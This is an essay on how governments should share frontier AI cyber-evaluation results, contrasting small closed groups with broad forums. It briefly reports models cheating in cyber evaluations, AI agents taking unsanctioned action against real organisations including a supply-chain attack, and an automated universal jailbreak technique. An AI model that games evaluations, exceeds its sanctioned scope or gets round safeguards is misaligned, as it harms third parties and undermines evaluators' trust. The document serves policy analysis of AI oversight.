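# Where Governments Should Share Frontier AI Evaluation Results: Small Closed Groups and Broad Forums

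## Frontier AI evaluations and the governments that hold the results

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Evaluating one means testing what it can do, how it behaves and how well its safeguards work. Developers test their own models, and a few governments now test them too, mainly to learn whether a model could help someone break into computer networks or build a biological or chemical weapon. The best-known government evaluators are the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Both carry out pre-deployment evaluations, which test a model before its developer releases it.

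British testing began in November 2023, according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The American body started under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute, became CAISI in June 2025, and is now NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. Its assessments from the summer of 2026 use the older abbreviation, CAISI.

### What an evaluation produces

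An evaluation result can contain much more than one number. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), for example, reports a joint test that the two institutes ran in July 2026 on Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

K3 scored 32 percent on ExploitBench, a set of 41 recent vulnerabilities in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. GLM-5.2, until then the most cyber-capable open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download), scored 24 percent. Scores like these are useful for ranking models, but readers learn little from them about what an attacker could do.

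On individual tasks, K3 never achieved arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target machine. The most capable models achieved it on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks. The institutes also tested K3 on a simulated corporate network of about 20 machines, where a full attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models, and completed the attack in one attempt out of ten.

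These figures mean little without the elicitation method, the prompts, tools and settings that an evaluator uses to bring out a model's full capability. The institutes disabled the safeguards of the American closed models for the comparison, because they could not measure how well a model attacks if it refuses to try. They allowed K3 up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write, on the simulated network. UK AISI has found that raising the cap on computing power changes the capability that a test measures, and even how fast the frontier appears to advance. Another government therefore needs the set-up to interpret the score, but a good set-up can also be used to get the most dangerous performance out of the model.

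Evaluations also produce transcripts, which record step by step what the model wrote, which commands it ran and what came back. Evaluators need them to check their own scores. In July 2026 UK AISI reported cheating by models in all of its cyber capability evaluations, and a final score alone doesn't show whether a model cheated. But the transcript of a successful attack also includes the commands used to carry it out.

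Some tests also find vulnerabilities in the model's defences or in the product around it. OpenAI said its work with NIST gave it insights into two novel vulnerabilities, CyberScoop reported. In February 2026, UK AISI announced an automated technique for generating universal jailbreaks, which are inputs that get past a model's safeguards across many kinds of request. The technique works against the best-defended systems. Anyone who obtains the full details of such a finding can use them until the developer fixes the weakness.

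Finally, the two institutes judged that K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own if someone directs it to and gives it initial access. They qualified this by noting that the simulated network had no active defenders, the model was not penalised for setting off alarms, and the designers had built in a path for the attack. They also called the whole assessment preliminary, and their estimate of K3's overall cyber capability is based only on ExploitBench.

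The judgement is probably the part of a result that a minister or a central bank most needs, and it is among the easiest to publish. The K3 assessment includes the judgement, the scores, the task counts and the main test conditions, but no transcripts or prompts. Some parts of a result would do more harm than others if they leaked, so a government can share some without sharing all.

### Why so few governments have them

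A government needs the developer's consent to test a closed model before release, and most of the leading developers are American. On May 5, 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that cover testing before and after public release. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the centre had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased state-of-the-art models. The announcement does not list the evaluations, so outsiders cannot tell how many took place before release or how thorough any of them was.

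The findings are sensitive partly because of the terms of CAISI's agreements with developers. Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with reduced or no safeguards. Evaluators from other parts of the government may take part, and the agreements support testing in classified environments. A finding from a classified facility may need a formal decision before it can be shared, even with a close ally.

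These agreements added to earlier ones with Anthropic and OpenAI, the first of their kind, which NIST announced in *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. Both companies have since renegotiated their terms to fit the Trump administration's priorities. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* concluded that every major American frontier developer now took part, but it left out Meta, which the White House was still pressing to sign in late June, as Hale (2026) reported in *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'*.

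American policy keeps all this voluntary. In June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It calls for a framework through which developers can give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them, and states that nothing in the section authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance. The same section calls for a classified process to measure cyber capabilities, with the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) deciding which models count as "covered frontier models". It provides for sharing the assessments with developers and researchers, as appropriate, but does not mention allied governments.

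Critics have objected to the secrecy on domestic grounds. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides who meets it, with no outside check on errors and no public definition of a covered model. The administration finalised the voluntary framework in August but had not published it when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) appeared in September. The secrecy is a bigger problem for a foreign government, which may not learn that a finding exists.

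The EU's AI Act empowers the European Commission to request access to a general-purpose model when it investigates compliance or systemic risk. This power does not establish routine testing before release. In the most recent US commitments, companies that signed an accord with the White House agreed to hire private, external auditors by December 31, 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The milestones CNA reports do not include access for government testers.

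Britain has no major AI developer of its own, so UK AISI works almost entirely on foreign companies' models. AISI's review of 2025 lists a research partnership with Google DeepMind and government agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere that include commitments to work with the institute. AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* calls the collaborations with Anthropic and OpenAI voluntary. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* describes newer partnerships with the American and British institutes.

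Developers can withhold access that they give voluntarily. After a dispute in September 2026 over whether American companies should let Britain see new models, the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed on October 12 that the institute was testing the latest generation, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He was confident that the testing would continue, but added that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (The Indian Express, *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*).

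Other governments are starting to make their own arrangements. Two days after Narayan spoke, Anthropic signed a memorandum with Singapore's digital ministry and pledged technical exchanges to evaluate its models, according to *Anthropic to work with Singapore to evaluate AI models for safety* (Koh, 2026). These exchanges may not include access before release, so it would be premature to count Singapore alongside the United States and Britain on this evidence.

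A government also needs staff and secure computers. Australia signed an agreement with Britain in May 2026 while it was still setting up its own institute. Any government with enough staff and computing power can test open-weight models without asking the developer. UK AISI found in 2026 that two leading open models matched the cyber performance of closed models from four to seven months earlier. A capable government outside the agreements could therefore learn a good deal about cyber risk by itself, but only months after closed models had reached the same capabilities, and it would still know nothing about closed models awaiting release.

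It is unsettled which part of the US government controls the American findings. In October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that three of the centre's senior officials would move to the White House. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) carried an Associated Press story that the centre's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. A partner that negotiates with the Commerce Department may find that another part of the government decides whether to release a finding.

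### Results, methods and incidents

Governments that announce cooperation on AI testing often leave unclear whether they will exchange evaluation results, evaluation methods or incident reports. An evaluation result describes how a particular model performed, such as K3 finishing the simulated attack once in ten attempts. An evaluation method sets out how to test any model, including how many attempts to allow, how to detect cheating and how to report uncertainty. An incident report describes something that happened, such as an AI agent breaking out of a test and attacking a real company.

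The Australian Government's *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026), which describes the UK–Australia agreement, combines sharing information on emerging capabilities and sharing best practices for testing in a single aim. Two institutes could meet that aim for years by exchanging methods without ever sharing a transcript. Methods are much easier to share publicly than transcripts. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of public evaluators, has published a list of key practices and open questions, which NIST announced on its website. Some elicitation methods are exceptions, because prompts that bring out a dangerous capability may work just as well for an attacker.

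*Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, distinguishes three activities. The Forum is an industry body whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The brief describes information sharing as continuous and usually voluntary, running in several directions and aiming to prevent harm. Incident reporting starts with a specific event that meets a defined threshold. It generally runs one way, from a company to an authority, usually because a law or an order requires it. Incident response is the work of containing the damage. Evaluation results and methods both belong under information sharing.

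The Forum worries that companies will say less in a sharing group if mentioning a concerning finding there triggers a legal duty to report it. The brief therefore recommends voluntary channels for near-misses and early warnings, and formal reports for events above the threshold. The Forum's members would have to do the reporting, so they have an interest in keeping the duties narrow. The point about incentives is still valid, and it applies to governments too, because an institute will hesitate to pass on a tentative result if the recipient must treat it as an official alarm.

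A single event can produce all three kinds of information. During a routine cyber evaluation in 2026, AI agents that UK AISI was testing took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. The institute disclosed the incident publicly. On October 1 it described changes to the security of its test environment, which is information about method. Later that month it published an analysis of why the model, Anthropic's Mythos 5, had pursued an unsanctioned supply-chain attack, which is a finding about a model. Other governments might need the incident report within hours, while the analysis took the institute weeks or longer to produce.

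### The venues

Governments could exchange some of their frontier AI evaluation results in several existing forums. Most of them are older than frontier AI testing, and their members joined for other reasons.

| Venue | Members | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Bilateral agreements | Two governments, such as the UK and the US, or the UK and Australia | Cooperation between their evaluators |
| Five Eyes | Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US | Intelligence sharing |
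| G7 | Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the UK and the US, with the EU | Political coordination |
| International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science | Public evaluators from a limited set of governments | Common ways of measuring AI systems |
| OECD | Mostly high-income democracies | Policy standards and comparable data |
| G20 | Large economies, with the EU and the African Union | Economic coordination |
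| United Nations | Nearly all states | Discussion and agreement open to all of them |
| US–China talks | The United States and China | Direct contact on AI between rivals |

A government with a finding to share has to decide whom to tell. A small group, meaning a closed venue of two to about ten governments that choose their members, can keep prompts and transcripts away from people who would misuse them. It also protects the developer's secrets, and a developer whose secrets leak can refuse access to its next model. But K3's makers planned to let anyone in the world download it, and many of the weakly defended networks it might attack are in countries that have no evaluator and belong to no small group. Those governments could hear the warning in a broad forum, meaning one open to most states or to a large and politically varied membership.

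## Deciding which parts of a result can be shared

Before a government chooses between a small group and a broad forum, it has to decide what to share. The K3 assessment could be made public without its prompts and transcripts, but probably not with them. Lara Thurnherr's *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (2025) proposed a method for sorting such material by type. It was written for the British and American institutes, to work out what they should share with the other members of the new International Network, which had less direct access to information about frontier models.

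### Three questions and three outcomes

Thurnherr first considers whether sharing would help. When institutes agree on how to test, they make fewer conflicting demands on developers, who then have less reason to move to the country with the weakest standards. Sharing also builds trust in the two institutes that hold most of the information and saves the others from repeating finished work.

She then asks whether the information includes sensitive proprietary material, since an institute that shares it too widely could lose the developer's cooperation. Finally, she asks whether a leak could advance capability research or raise national security risks. This concern applies to elicitation methods, but even a result on its own can point a rival towards a line of research it had thought unpromising.

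Each of the two risk questions gets a yes, a no or an "unclear". If both answers are no, the institutes share the information with the Network by default. If at least one is unclear and neither is yes, they decide case by case, according to domestic priorities. If either answer is yes, they don't share the information with the Network for now, though they might still share it bilaterally with a trusted ally.

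| Outcome | What Thurnherr places there |
|---|---|
| Share with the Network by default | Evaluation standards, risk management standards, testing software, definitions of an AI incident, lessons on running an institute |
| Decide case by case | Detailed evaluation methods, results of tests made after release, pre-deployment results shared after release, preliminary research, risk estimates and forecasts |
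| Keep from the Network, perhaps share bilaterally | Pre-deployment results shared before release, access to unreleased models, proprietary model information, detailed reports of cyber incidents at developers |

The method is quick to use and rather strict. It counts benefit only at the start, as a reason to consider sharing at all, so a warning that could protect a hospital system gets the same answer as trivia if each has one yes against it. Thurnherr also mentions drawbacks of sharing that the method leaves out, such as staff time and the danger that every institute copies the same approach and nobody notices its faults.

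Real agreements don't follow Thurnherr's divisions very closely. The UK government's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks* lists best practices and research findings together. She would share best practices with anyone in the Network, but would decide case by case whether to share some research findings.

### How release changes a result's sensitivity

Thurnherr puts pre-deployment results in two categories, depending on whether the model has been released. Suppose an institute finishes testing a model in March and the developer releases it in May. She would withhold the findings from the Network in April but decide case by case whether to share them in June, even though the findings are the same.

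A leak would do more harm in April than in June. In April competitors have never used the product the file describes, so a leak would help commercial rivals, and perhaps rival states, judge how far ahead the developer is. By June they can open an account and run their own tests. The developer may still object if an institute gives detailed findings to foreign governments without asking, which is why Thurnherr does not move the file all the way to sharing by default.

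The American and British institutes followed a similar order when they tested OpenAI's o1 model. According to NIST, they compared it with earlier models on cyber, biology and software development, and gave OpenAI the findings before the model's public release. NIST also published an account of the tests.

For the government receiving a warning, though, the best time is before release, when it can still prepare. Britain had tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and acted on the findings by mid-April 2026. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus* reported that Germany's federal cyber agency, the BSI, was talking to Anthropic at the time but had no direct access to the model. If Britain had withheld all its findings until a general release, Germany would have gone without them when it had the least information of its own.

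Releasing a model can also make a finding about it more dangerous. A jailbreak for an unreleased model is little use to most attackers, because only a few testers can reach the model. Once the developer releases the model publicly, anyone with an account can try the jailbreak. Thurnherr's timing rule therefore fits commercial secrets much better than it fits weaknesses in a model's safeguards.

The date of release has become harder to identify, too. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7 but decided against releasing it publicly. Instead, it formed Project Glasswing, a group of technology and security companies that would work on the vulnerabilities, according to the law firm CMS's *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models*. UK AISI published its evaluation on a public website that same month and later described the work as pre-deployment testing.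 On a strict reading of Thurnherr, Britain should not have shared these results even with the Network.

OpenAI similarly shared its own findings in *Path to Astra*, which described GPT-6 Astra's cyber capabilities before the model's release. Anthropic and OpenAI had both told the public that a very capable model existed, so an evaluator who confirmed it gave away little. The developer's announcement may therefore be a better dividing line than the release, at least for the broad finding. For an unannounced model, Thurnherr's placement still looks right.

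### The Mythos Preview evaluation, part by part

Thurnherr says future work should split her categories more finely. UK AISI's April evaluation is a good case to try this on because it produced several kinds of information and the institute published some of them.

The test used The Last Ones, a simulated corporate network with a 32-step attack like the one K3 later faced. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview completed it in 3 of 10 attempts and was the first model to do so. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

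Thurnherr did not assess this evaluation. The placements below come from applying her questions to each part of it, and they assume the model stopped being secret when Anthropic announced it.

| Part of the result | Before the announcement | After the announcement | In AISI's post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headline finding | Keep from the Network | Share by default | Yes |
| Task-level results | Keep from the Network | Scores by default, step-by-step failures case by case | Scores and averages |
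| Transcripts | Keep from the Network | Keep from the Network | No |
| Vulnerabilities in the simulated network | Case by case | Case by case | No |
| Elicitation method | Prompts and tools case by case | Settings by default, prompts and tools case by case | Main settings |

The main finding was that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended company systems on its own, once someone had directed it and given it network access. After April 7 this finding was no longer really proprietary, and it revealed no attack technique. Network defenders everywhere could use it. AISI added advice on security updates, access controls and logging, along with caveats much like those in the K3 assessment. Thurnherr worries that a published risk estimate may encourage a malicious actor to seek unauthorised access to the model. That concern applies here, but Anthropic had already advertised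 the capability.

AISI also published many task-level results. Mythos Preview succeeded 73 percent of the time on expert-level exercises in finding and exploiting weaknesses. It failed to complete a second simulation, of an industrial system called Cooling Tower, because it got stuck in the ordinary office IT around the industrial part. These scores can go to the Network by default. Sharing a log of where each attempt failed needs more thought, because defenders could use it to learn which protections hold up, but attackers could also learn where the model needs human help.

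Transcripts belong in the most restricted group. They contain working commands, so the answer to the security question is yes. They may also be commercially sensitive, since a rival could train its own model on long records of a better model at work. Another public evaluator would still want them to check that the three completed attacks were genuine. Thurnherr's bilateral route makes sense for this sort of material.

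The vulnerabilities in this example are less sensitive than they sound. AISI's designers built them into The Last Ones, so a leak would not expose a real company. It could still ruin the test if the details ended up in the training data of later models. That is a reason for caution with every recipient, but Thurnherr's two risk questions don't cover it.

Real flaws in software that people use need different handling. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that when OpenAI tested Astra on recently disclosed, high-severity vulnerabilities, the model found and used two that nobody had known about. Thurnherr has no category for tests that reveal new vulnerabilities in other people's software. Her closest category is cyber incidents at developers, which she would keep from the Network. The people who can fix a new vulnerability need the details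 most, and few allied governments would need them before it is fixed. When to share the details more widely therefore depends on the date of the fix, regardless of when the developer releases the model.

AISI published the main settings of its elicitation method: ten attempts, up to 100 million tokens each, explicit instructions to attack, and access to the network. These settings would help an attacker very little. The exact prompts and the software that ran the model could help someone reproduce the performance, so they belong with the detailed methods that Thurnherr would judge case by case. AISI's post contains neither, but it refers readers to a separate paper for a fuller description of the simulation.

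### The case for disclosing the method

ISED, Canada's federal innovation department, makes transparency the default in its 2026 guidance, *What information should AI evaluators share?*, and expects evaluators to have a reason for anything they withhold. This reverses the approach of Thurnherr, who looks for reasons to think that sharing is safe enough. The guidance is part of a series by members of the International Network.

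ISED proposes that every report state the purpose of the test, the method, the exact model and its settings, the uncertainty and limits of the result, and any conflict of interest. Without these details, readers cannot tell whether a test measured what its makers claim or whether two scores are comparable.

A bare score can easily mislead, as the Mythos results show. A month after its first report, UK AISI tested a newer checkpoint, or later version, of Mythos Preview. It completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. A ministry that had recorded only "Mythos Preview, 3 of 10" from the first report would now have an outdated score, even though the model's name hadn't changed.

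Test settings can distort a comparison just as badly. On one set of shorter cyber tasks, AISI runs models with simple supporting software and limits them to 2.5 million tokens per task, a fortieth of what it allows on the simulated networks. AISI acknowledges that these settings understate what the models can do. It keeps the token limit so that it can compare models over time, and because the newest models succeed too often without it for the tasks to give a useful measure. Two governments could therefore test the same model competently and report very different abilities because they used different settings.

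A difference between two scores may also be due to chance. ISED gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. Its 95 percent confidence interval, roughly the range of scores to expect on similar questions, runs from 74 to 89 percent, so a model that scores 87 may be no better. With only ten attempts, chance matters far more. If the attempts are independent, the 95 percent Wilson interval, a standard calculation, is about 11 to 60 percent for 3 successes in 10 and about 31 to 83 percent for 6 in 10. These ranges overlap so much that the counts on The Last Ones are not enough by themselves to establish that the newer checkpoint was better. Its success on Cooling Tower, which the earlier version never completed, makes the improvement more believable.

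AISI's April post covers purpose, settings and limits well, judged by ISED's list. It plots the spread between the best and worst runs, but gives no confidence interval for the completion rate. It also doesn't explain the terms on which Anthropic gave the institute access, which a sceptical foreign reader might want to know.

ISED wants evaluators to withhold dangerous test material, lessons from attacks on a model's safeguards, and enough of the test questions to keep them out of future training data. An evaluator can describe how it built and checked a dangerous dataset instead of publishing it, and perhaps add some synthetic examples. This usefully extends Thurnherr's scheme, because an institute can share part of a detailed method without having to decide whether the whole method can be shared.

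ISED also sets the level of detail by audience: the public, trusted actors such as governments and evaluation networks, and the developers, who may need vulnerabilities in full. It would allow evaluators to send documented jailbreak methods securely to trustworthy institutions, such as members of the International Network. Thurnherr's rule, by contrast, would keep such methods out of the Network, because a leak would clearly raise security risks.

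The disagreement is mostly about how far to trust the Network. In early 2025 Thurnherr thought it was not yet a suitable place for reports on developers' security incidents. ISED, which speaks for a member, assumes "appropriate controls" but does not specify them. Each additional recipient also adds a place from which a file can leak. Thurnherr's caution seems the safer choice for a working jailbreak until the members can point to rules they have used, but it is a poor argument for withholding token limits or error ranges.

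When a model is closed, publishing the test method is not enough to let other governments check the result. In April, German officials could not have repeated AISI's test even with every detail of its set-up, because they had no access to Mythos Preview. They could have judged whether the test was sensible, but they would have had to trust AISI's account of what happened in it. To check that account, a government needs either the model or the transcripts.

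### What the 2026 models change

Thurnherr finished her paper before models that can carry out long cyberattacks appeared, and she expected the framework to need frequent revision. Her advice on standards is still sound. Britain's technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said in April 2026 that the country would publish best practice on evaluating models and that many other governments wanted to learn from AISI's work, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). Sharing such practices involves little proprietary material and helps newer institutes most.

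Her placement of post-release test results now looks too cautious for scores and too loose for transcripts. AISI openly publishes cyber results for open-weight models, including their performance on The Last Ones. An institute doesn't need special access to test these models, so it can't lose that access by publishing the results.

Transcripts have probably become more sensitive, because the tests have come closer to real networks. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) reported on a harder simulation, with stronger security controls and no planted route for an attacker. With their cyber safeguards switched off, both Astra models solved it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. A transcript from The Last Ones shows a model following a route the designers had laid, whereas one from Zero Energy shows how a model found a route through a network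 whose designers had tried to leave none, and some of its methods may also work on real companies' networks.

The headline result was still safe to publish. AISI released a technical report, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), alongside the announcement. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to deal with vulnerabilities within hours rather than days. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*, he also cautioned that the results did not prove that AI could reliably break into any hardened organisation, or that a model could evade a capable security team. Companies could act on all of this information without seeing any of the commands.

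Keeping a model's capabilities secret also gains little time, because open models soon catch up. In cyber performance, they trail closed models by four to seven months, down from six to ten months in AISI's earlier work. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* adds that users can easily get around the safeguards on open models. AISI cautions that the lag may not hold for the large jump that came with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. But Kimi K3 completed what appears to be the same attack as Mythos Preview only three months after AISI reported the first completion by any model.

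If a government withholds a headline finding from its partners in April, anyone with enough computing power may be able to discover it by autumn. The other parts of a result stay sensitive for different lengths of time. A software flaw remains dangerous until someone fixes it and users install the fix, and a test set loses much of its value the first time it leaks. An institute would do better to give each part its own review date than to give the whole file one classification.

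## Deciding how many governments should receive a result

After sorting a result by sensitivity, a government has to decide how many other governments should receive each part. Small groups are less likely to leak it, but broad forums reach more of the countries at risk. Much of the research on this choice comes from trade, climate and nuclear policy, so it needs some adjusting to fit AI evaluations.

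### How the risk of a leak adds up

A rough calculation with invented numbers illustrates how quickly the risk of a leak grows with the number of recipients. Suppose that each government receiving a file has the same probability, p, of leaking it, independently of the others. All n recipients keep the secret with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one leak is 1 − (1 − p)^n. If p is 2 percent, that chance is about 4 percent for two recipients, 10 percent for five, 18 percent for ten and 98 percent for 193, the number of UN member states.

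Adding one more government to a group of n raises the risk of a leak by p(1 − p)^n, the newcomer's chance of leaking multiplied by the chance that nobody else has leaked. The third member adds 1.9 percentage points, the eleventh adds 1.6, and the 193rd adds only 0.04 because another member has almost certainly leaked the result already.

The calculation must also include benefits. Suppose the first two recipients are close partners who can check the result, and sharing with each adds 10 units of benefit. Each further recipient adds 1 unit. A leak does 100 units of damage if the finding is fairly harmless and 300 if it would help an attacker.

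| Recipients | Chance of a leak | Net benefit if a leak costs 100 | Net benefit if a leak costs 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4% | 16 | 8 |
| 5 | 10% | 13 | −6 |
| 10 | 18% | 10 | −27 |
| 35 | 51% | 2 | −99 |
| 193 | 98% | 113 | −83 |

Telling every government is easily the best choice for the less harmful finding, but the government should stop at two for the dangerous one. A group of 35 does badly in both columns because it carries more than half the leak risk of telling every government and reaches fewer than a fifth of them.

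A government that is ready to share a result with all 193 UN members might as well publish it. A confidential notice sent that widely would almost certainly leak, and whoever obtained it first would have a head start over the hospitals and banks that the sender wanted to protect.

Medium-sized groups can still make sense if their members have a use for the material. If ten governments could each gain 10 units from the dangerous finding, a group of ten would have a net gain of 45 units, more than a group of two or 193. So a sixth or seventh member needs to have a use for the finding, beyond being friendly and interested.

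### Where the calculation goes wrong

Choosing recipients well can matter more than limiting their number, because some governments are more likely to leak than others. If nine of the ten recipients each have a 0.5 percent chance of leaking and the tenth has a 15 percent chance, the combined risk is 19 percent, almost the same as before. Leaving out the tenth government cuts the risk to 4 percent, while leaving out any of the others hardly changes it.

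Leaks are not independent either. If all ten governments read the file on one shared system, a single break-in exposes it, so the security of that system matters more than the number of governments. *Secrets in Global Governance* (Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson, 2020) studies how international organisations handle similar problems. According to a 2018 draft of the book's theory chapter, one official said that member states expected a few countries known for cyber-espionage to get into some of his organisation's systems. Those systems were still useful because they kept out nearly everyone else.

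That official's answer would reassure some evaluators more than others, depending on what the file contains. Losing a jailbreak to one foreign intelligence service may be tolerable, since the service might well find its own. But if the file contains a developer's trade secrets, a leak to an intelligence service belonging to the developer's main rival could be the worst possible.

The calculation's most serious omission is the developer. It treats each file separately, but a developer that gives a government access to its models will judge that government on its whole record. If each of five recipients has a 2 percent chance of leaking a file, the risk of at least one leak is 10 percent for one file but 64 percent over ten files. With two recipients, it is still 33 percent over ten files. If the developer withdraws after the first leak, the government and its partners lose every later result.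 Developers may also withhold information without saying so, and an institute might not know what to ask for, as Thurnherr points out.

A leak can therefore do far more damage than the contents of the file would alone, which is a strong argument for very small groups when a developer regards the material as its own. Originator control, which bars recipients from passing information on without the supplier's consent, reduces the risk but can't prevent theft. Publication is safer in this one respect, because a headline finding can't be leaked if the developer has agreed to its release.

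### Frankness, speed and discipline

Officials speak more freely when they know who is listening. An evaluator might tell two colleagues that a model seems to have cheated in half of its runs, or that the test environment had a flaw, but leave both remarks out of a paper for thirty ministries. Such doubts are often what another evaluator most needs to hear, since its own tests may have the same flaw. But two or three close partners can also share a mistake, and nobody outside the group will correct them. They can reduce that danger by publishing the method and scores once they have finished arguing, even if the argument stays private.

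Small groups also tend to be quicker. In *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*, Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024) argue that including more countries brings political support but slows the work and makes its common purpose less clear. As an example of thorough inclusion, they cite the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, where representatives of 195 governments approve the summary for policymakers line by line. The whole process typically takes five to seven years, while open-weight models catch up with closed ones within months.

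The comparison is a little unfair to broad forums, because most of their delay comes from negotiating a text. A secretariat could send a warning to every member in an afternoon if nobody had to approve the wording. But members may well want to approve it when a finding names one of their own companies. Critics have accused the climate panel of making overly optimistic predictions for the sake of political compromise, and governments would apply similar pressure over a finding about a national AI champion.

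The best-known argument for small groups is also about getting things done. In *Minilateralism* (2009), the journalist Moisés Naím observed that large groups of countries had not reached a major agreement in more than a decade. He proposed inviting "the smallest possible number of countries needed to have the largest possible impact". This "magic number" varies by problem. He put it at about 20 for climate change, because the 20 biggest polluters produced 75 percent of greenhouse gas emissions. For nuclear proliferation he put it at 21, which covered the nuclear powers and several other states with a strong interest in the issue.

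For AI evaluations, the number depends on what the group is for. Only a handful of governments can test unreleased models, so a group that produces and checks test results can be very small. A group meant to protect computer networks from a model anyone can download would need to include almost every country. Naím counted the countries that suffer from a problem as well as those that can solve it. His dozen for African poverty include the sub-Saharan countries most in need, and his 19 for HIV/AIDS are the countries where nearly two thirds of the deaths occurred. His principle supports a small group for testing, but gives that group little reason to withhold warnings from other countries.

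The last advantage of a small group is that its members are easier to discipline. A government that leaks a file has less hope of staying hidden in a group of three than in a group of thirty, because there are fewer suspects. Members also risk losing the benefits of belonging. Falkner (2015), writing about climate clubs, argued that benefits for members can strengthen cooperation and reduce free-riding. Early findings about unreleased models are one such benefit, and a supplier can stop sending them to a member that leaks or never contributes.

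If this works, p is lower in a small group than in a large one, and the calculation above understates the advantage of a small group. It may not work well between close allies, because openly excluding one is politically awkward. The supplier might instead send less detailed files without saying so, and the group would continue to exist but be of little use.

### The case for a broad forum

A warning is most useful to a government that could not have discovered the danger itself, as Germany couldn't with Mythos Preview. Many of these governments may lack the staff to act on a transcript, but a hospital's IT department needs only the warning to start installing updates.

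Sharing a result with more governments can also mean better checking, if those governments can test the result themselves. K3's weights are open, so Chinese or Indian evaluators who doubted the British and American judgement of it could run the model. When a model is closed and governments receive only the same two-page summary, a hundred of them can check the result hardly better than two could.

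Deciding how many governments to include also raises the question of who has a right to take part. *Multilateralism with small and large numbers* (Kahler, 1992) describes how the United States defined multilateralism after 1945 partly in opposition to bilateral and discriminatory deals. Americans believed that such deals gave powerful states more leverage over weak ones and made conflict more likely. The new trade and financial institutions set conditions for joining that a poor country could hope to meet.

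Kahler discusses the economist Mancur Olson's work on why large groups struggle to provide things that benefit everyone, and looks at negotiations over trade, the law of the sea and the ozone layer. The ozone case suggests that an agreement can be threatened when too few countries join. By 1989, three of the countries likely to become the largest users of ozone-destroying chemicals had ratified the Montreal Protocol, but only fourteen developing countries had become parties. Kahler cites the diplomat Richard Benedick's view that the threat was real. AI has a similar weakness, because a developer in a country that belongs to no group can release a dangerous open-weight model to everyone.

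Naím expected excluded countries to call his proposal undemocratic. His answer was that a small group can break the deadlock first and then admit any country willing to accept its rules. *The New “New Multilateralism”* (Patrick, 2015) gives the example of the Proliferation Security Initiative, which the United States and a handful of like-minded countries founded in 2003 to intercept shipments of weapons of mass destruction. Other countries could join if they endorsed the founders' norms. This helps the founders preserve the group's purpose as it grows, but later members have to accept rules they had no part in writing. That seems fair for rules on handling secret files, but it is harder to defend if the group also decides what level of danger is acceptable.

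Patrick thinks the growth of small, informal groups, known as minilateralism, is good on balance, and he complains that the G20's diversity tended to produce weak, lowest-common-denominator coordination. But he found little concrete evidence that ad hoc groups achieve more than formal organisations. He also argues that they let powerful states choose whichever forum suits them and that they weaken accountability. He worries most, on moral grounds, that they will replace public goods with club goods, which benefit only the members.

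The last point applies especially to evaluation results, because one more country can use a warning without leaving less of it for the others. The only good reason to withhold a warning, then, is that sharing it could cause harm. A small group that keeps headline findings to itself as a perk of membership turns a public good into a club good without improving security. This is an awkward consequence of Falkner's argument, since the same perk encourages members to follow the group's rules. A group could avoid the conflict by releasing the warnings and reserving the transcripts and early access for its members.

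*Debating “Minilateralism”* (2009), a post on the international law blog Opinio Juris, objected that Naím and the bloggers who replied to him had almost entirely ignored norms and legality. A closed group's agreement creates no duty for countries outside it, which matters much more if the group wants those countries to keep a model off their market than if it only wants to warn them about it.

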